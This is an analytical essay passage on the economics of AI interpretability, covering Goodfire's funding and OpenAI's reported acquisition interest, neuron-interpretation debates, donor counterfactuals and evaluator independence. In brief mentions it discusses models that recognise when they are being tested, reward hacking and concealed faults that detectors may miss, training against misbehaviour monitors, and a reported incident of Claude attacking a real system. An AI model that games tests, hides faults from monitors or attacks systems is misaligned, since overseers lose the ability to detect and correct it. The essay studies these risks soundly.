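Another possibility is that they expect a larger company to buy Goodfire. At a price of $5 billion, a 12% stake would be worth $600 million, four times what the Series B investors paid, even if Goodfire had hardly any customers. The valuation is good evidence that some investors expect Goodfire to become very valuable to somebody, but it is very little evidence of current revenue or of the share of future revenue they expect from debugging.

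### OpenAI's interest in buying the company

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation in February. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to explain the summer's security breaches. A company in that position may be willing to pay more than Goodfire would be worth to an ordinary investor, and the reported price was exploratory rather than a firm offer.

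According to Mowshowitz, who summarised the reporting, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This could mean that its leaders expect the company to be worth more than $5 billion, or that they think it will do more good by working with many developers. The second reading is plausible because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Both motives may have favoured refusing. The explanation is flattering to Goodfire and may leave out disagreements over terms.

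Goodfire's researchers are now due to help debug OpenAI's training runs, so OpenAI got some of what it wanted without acquiring the company. An acquisition would also have given it exclusive control of Goodfire's staff and platform, and other developers would have lost a supplier.

### The research that caught Altman's attention

According to The Information, the work by Nick Cammarata that interested Altman during the talks is controversial. The publication was probably referring to a 26,000-word blog post by Cammarata that caused a wide debate in October 2026. Cammarata had endorsed Goodfire when it announced its seed round, saying it was the best team to bring interpretability research into practical use.

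In a post, Goodfire researcher Cammarata challenges the usual explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret, which is that a model has more concepts than neurons (called superposition). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes his main example. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it responds to a V shape found in both.

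If many neurons turn out to be like this, much of the apparent tangle comes from researchers misreading them. Engineers could then read a network without first training an SAE, which would make debugging cheaper.

Some readers were very enthusiastic, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Several researchers were not convinced:

- For Chris Potts, at Stanford University, the argument is mostly a hunch, and the hard problems of interpretability remain as hard as before.
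- Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, objected that the public would come away with too optimistic an impression. By Hilton's estimate, researchers understand under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.
- Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

Cammarata agrees that some people have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If most of the meaning is in combinations, engineers will still need SAEs or something similar.

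The example also comes from an image model, which is easier to interpret than a language model. Amodei writes that by 2020 researchers had found readable neurons in image models, including a car detector that responded to wheels below the body of a car. Anthropic later found some readable neurons in language models too, but most neurons there responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. One reinterpreted neuron in Inception v1 is therefore weak evidence about a model like GPT-6.

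Cammarata and colleagues plan to publish results on modern language models soon. Those results would be convincing only if they covered a large random sample of neurons rather than a few that worked out well. An equivalent test for the cat-and-car neuron would show the network V shapes without cats or cars, and cats with the V shape hidden. Until such results exist, a buyer drawn to this research would be paying for a promising idea rather than a working debugging tool.

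### Amodei's case for a commercial advantage

Amodei has argued that paying for interpretability is in companies' own interest. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers highly value explanations. He added that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability themselves.

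Amodei's clearest example is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. A lender can't use a model for this if nobody knows why it rejected an applicant. He also expects better interpretability to allow models to be used in high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because it would help developers limit what can go wrong.

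The demand he describes is real, but current tools are poorly suited to it. An engineer can use an explanation that is right half the time, because testing a wrong one only wastes some time. A lender that gives an applicant a false reason has already harmed that person and may have broken the law. Both natural-language readouts and attribution graphs can misdescribe what a model did, so selling explanations to regulated industries requires much more reliable tools than debugging does. A lender could also avoid the problem by making the decision with a simpler statistical model that people can check by hand.

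Companies also have trouble keeping a commercial advantage when they publish how it works. Anthropic's attribution-graph paper and free library helped the field, but they also gave competitors much of the method. Amodei may not mind, since his essay urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire fits the kind of spending he hoped for, although the security breaches explain it better than fear of losing customers to Anthropic.

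### Whether donors should leave debugging to companies

If debugging saves companies money, they should be willing to pay for it without encouragement. Donors could then do more good by supporting work that companies neglect. The reasoning depends on what would have happened without the donation:

value of a grant = benefit of the project × (1 − chance that someone else would have paid)

Suppose a better feature browser would bring $10 million of benefit, but there is an 80% chance that a company would have paid for it anyway. A grant for it is then worth $2 million. An independent test of whether feature browsers mislead their users might bring only $5 million of benefit, but if there is a 10% chance that anyone else would pay for it, a grant is worth $4.5 million. If the two projects cost the same, a donor should choose the test.

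It is hard for a donor to estimate the chance that someone else would pay for this work. Goodfire's $207 million makes the chance look high, but the money came from investors, who could stop funding the company if sales disappoint. Sales might well disappoint, because cheaper black-box methods often did as well as the internal tools in the blind tests. A donor who left the field because companies and investors seemed to be funding it could then find it without funding.

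A company that pays for a debugging tool may keep it secret, and then academics and smaller developers gain nothing from it. So a grant for an open version can be worthwhile even when private funding is almost certain. Grants may also fund more research per dollar outside companies, since Amodei points out that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources.

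The argument for leaving debugging to companies works well for commercial products like Silico but is much weaker for interpretability as a whole. Donors would do better to judge each project by who else would pay for it and whether those funders would share the results.

### Tools that customers and safety researchers both need

A more optimistic view is that paying customers will finance tools that safety research needs anyway, and there is some evidence for this. Goodfire adapted its software to record activations from a model with a trillion parameters, which is useful for any study of a large model. Its preference-data pipeline, which is being built into a commercial product, revealed that training on a public dataset made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Goodfire also released its early SAEs to the public.

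Revenue can fund research that no customer ordered. In June 2026, Goodfire published work on detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested. A company selling a chatbot has little reason to pay for that work, but it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on safety tests.

But customers and safety researchers need different things from a tool. A customer with a faulty model wants to find the most likely cause quickly and cheaply, and can check afterwards whether the fault is gone. A safety researcher often needs evidence that a fault is absent, including one the model might be concealing. A detector that catches 90% of ordinary reward hacking could be an excellent product and still miss the one case in which a model is concealing something serious. If developers improve their tools mainly by fixing faults in customers' models, the tools may become very good at finding common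 faults but not much better at finding rare, hidden ones.

Lindsey's list of priorities at Anthropic suggests that debugging and safety research overlap more inside a laboratory. The team that investigates why Claude attacked a real system is debugging the model and doing safety research at the same time. Goodfire gets useful practice with its tools from helping a specialised developer find out why its robot is unstable, but it learns less about deception.

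### Whether debugging speeds up dangerous progress

Anything that makes training cheaper or more reliable could also help laboratories build more powerful models sooner, though the direct effect of avoiding failed runs may be small. If a tool has a 5% chance of saving a laboratory from repeating a 90-day training run, it saves 4.5 days on average. This assumes the laboratory would otherwise have noticed the fault and restarted from the beginning. Laboratories can often return to a recent checkpoint instead and lose much less time.

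The effect could be larger if the tools help developers train better models from the same data, which Goodfire hopes to achieve with intentional design. An essay on the subject by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, appeared in February 2026. In a public exchange with him afterwards, one critic argued that the company would make interpretability harder overall, because it was openly willing to train models against the measurements that researchers use to detect misbehaviour. McGrath replied that he would support such training in a frontier model only after finding a strong solution to that problem.

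McGrath and the critic also disagreed about how important this kind of training is to Goodfire's business. McGrath said it was only one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profitability. The critic pointed to Goodfire's marketing and said that people who had worked with the company described the technique as crucial to its sales pitch. The customers Goodfire has named mostly wanted monitors or scientific results, which fits McGrath's account better, although a technique can matter a lot to investors before any customer buys it.

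### Which customers Goodfire would accept

In the same exchange, the critic asked whether leading AI laboratories would be among Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this highly unlikely, and gave commercial reasons:

- There are very few such laboratories, and any of them would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile.
- A laboratory paying that much would have a strong incentive to do the work itself, and its staff would already have most of the necessary skills.
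- The best techniques would probably require major changes to the laboratory's training software. Goodfire could hardly make those changes without revealing how its methods work.

McGrath still refused to rule such customers out. Goodfire might want to sell them monitors for finished models, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or methods with limited effects on a model's abilities, such as ways to reduce hallucinations. He also argued that a very good alignment technique would be worthless unless somebody used it on the models that mattered. His one firm commitment was that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic welcomed this but asked how Goodfire could keep the commitment while serving laboratories that openly pursue that goal.

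The critic expected a partnership with a laboratory to eventually lead to an acquisition. Nine months later, OpenAI had explored acquiring Goodfire, and Goodfire had agreed to help with OpenAI's training runs. The critic was right about where the demand would come from, but Goodfire's refusal to sell counts in McGrath's favour. The agreement doesn't contradict what McGrath said about customers, because he had allowed for such work and nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI is paying for it. But it makes the critic's question about self-improvement more urgent. Goodfire could help by saying publicly which tasks it would refuse to do for OpenAI.

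### Money, access and independence

A company doesn't need much independence from a laboratory to help debug its models. If Goodfire finds the cause of a fault, OpenAI's engineers can check the finding, and both companies benefit when it is correct. Independence matters when outsiders have to rely on a finding they can't check, such as a statement that a model shows no sign of deception. A company that wants more work from a laboratory has a reason to judge its models leniently.

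Goodfire has unusually complicated interests. Anthropic is one of its investors, OpenAI has tried to buy it, and Goodfire's researchers will examine OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI's rules for its outside assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. They will be most useful if the public can also see the disclosures.

Refusing payment makes an evaluator more independent, but a laboratory can still influence it through access. Transluce accepts no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The two organisations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that hopes for better access next year may hesitate to write a harsh report. Transluce has some protection against this, because it can publish which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes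 to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI narrowed the scope of Apollo's four-month assessment. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against their users or whether the safeguards would detect it, and more funding for Apollo would not solve this problem.

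Outside evaluation can be very valuable to the public even when the company being evaluated would not have paid for it. NPR reports that an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, which no customer would order a debugging report to bring about.

### Work with few paying customers

Several kinds of interpretability research have weak commercial demand even if debugging turns out to be profitable.

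| Work | Why few customers would pay for it |
|---|---|
| Testing whether the tools mislead the people who use them | Vendors risk showing that their own products don't work |
| Auditing a laboratory's models for the public | The laboratory controls access and may dislike the result |
| Keeping some tools out of training as an independent check | The developer gives up an immediate improvement for a benefit that goes largely to others |
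| Basic research on how networks store concepts | Competitors can use the results, and nobody knows which products they will improve |
| Free tools for studying open models | The users pay nothing |
| Studying whether an AI system could be sentient | No product depends on the answer, and some answers could be expensive |

Companies sometimes fund this work even though demand for it is weak. Google DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs, Anthropic ran auditing games that some of its own teams lost, and Amodei's essay mentions sentience as a question that interpretability could help with. Laboratories pay for this work because they care about safety, want to attract researchers or hope to improve their reputation, but they can stop whenever money gets tight or the results become awkward.

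Testing the tools is probably the best opportunity for donors. It can be done on open models, it costs little compared with training a large model, and companies would learn from it whether debugging products are worth buying. Public audits of the largest models are harder to support with money alone, because a donor can pay an auditor's salary, but the laboratory decides whether the auditor can see the activations unless a government requires it to give access.
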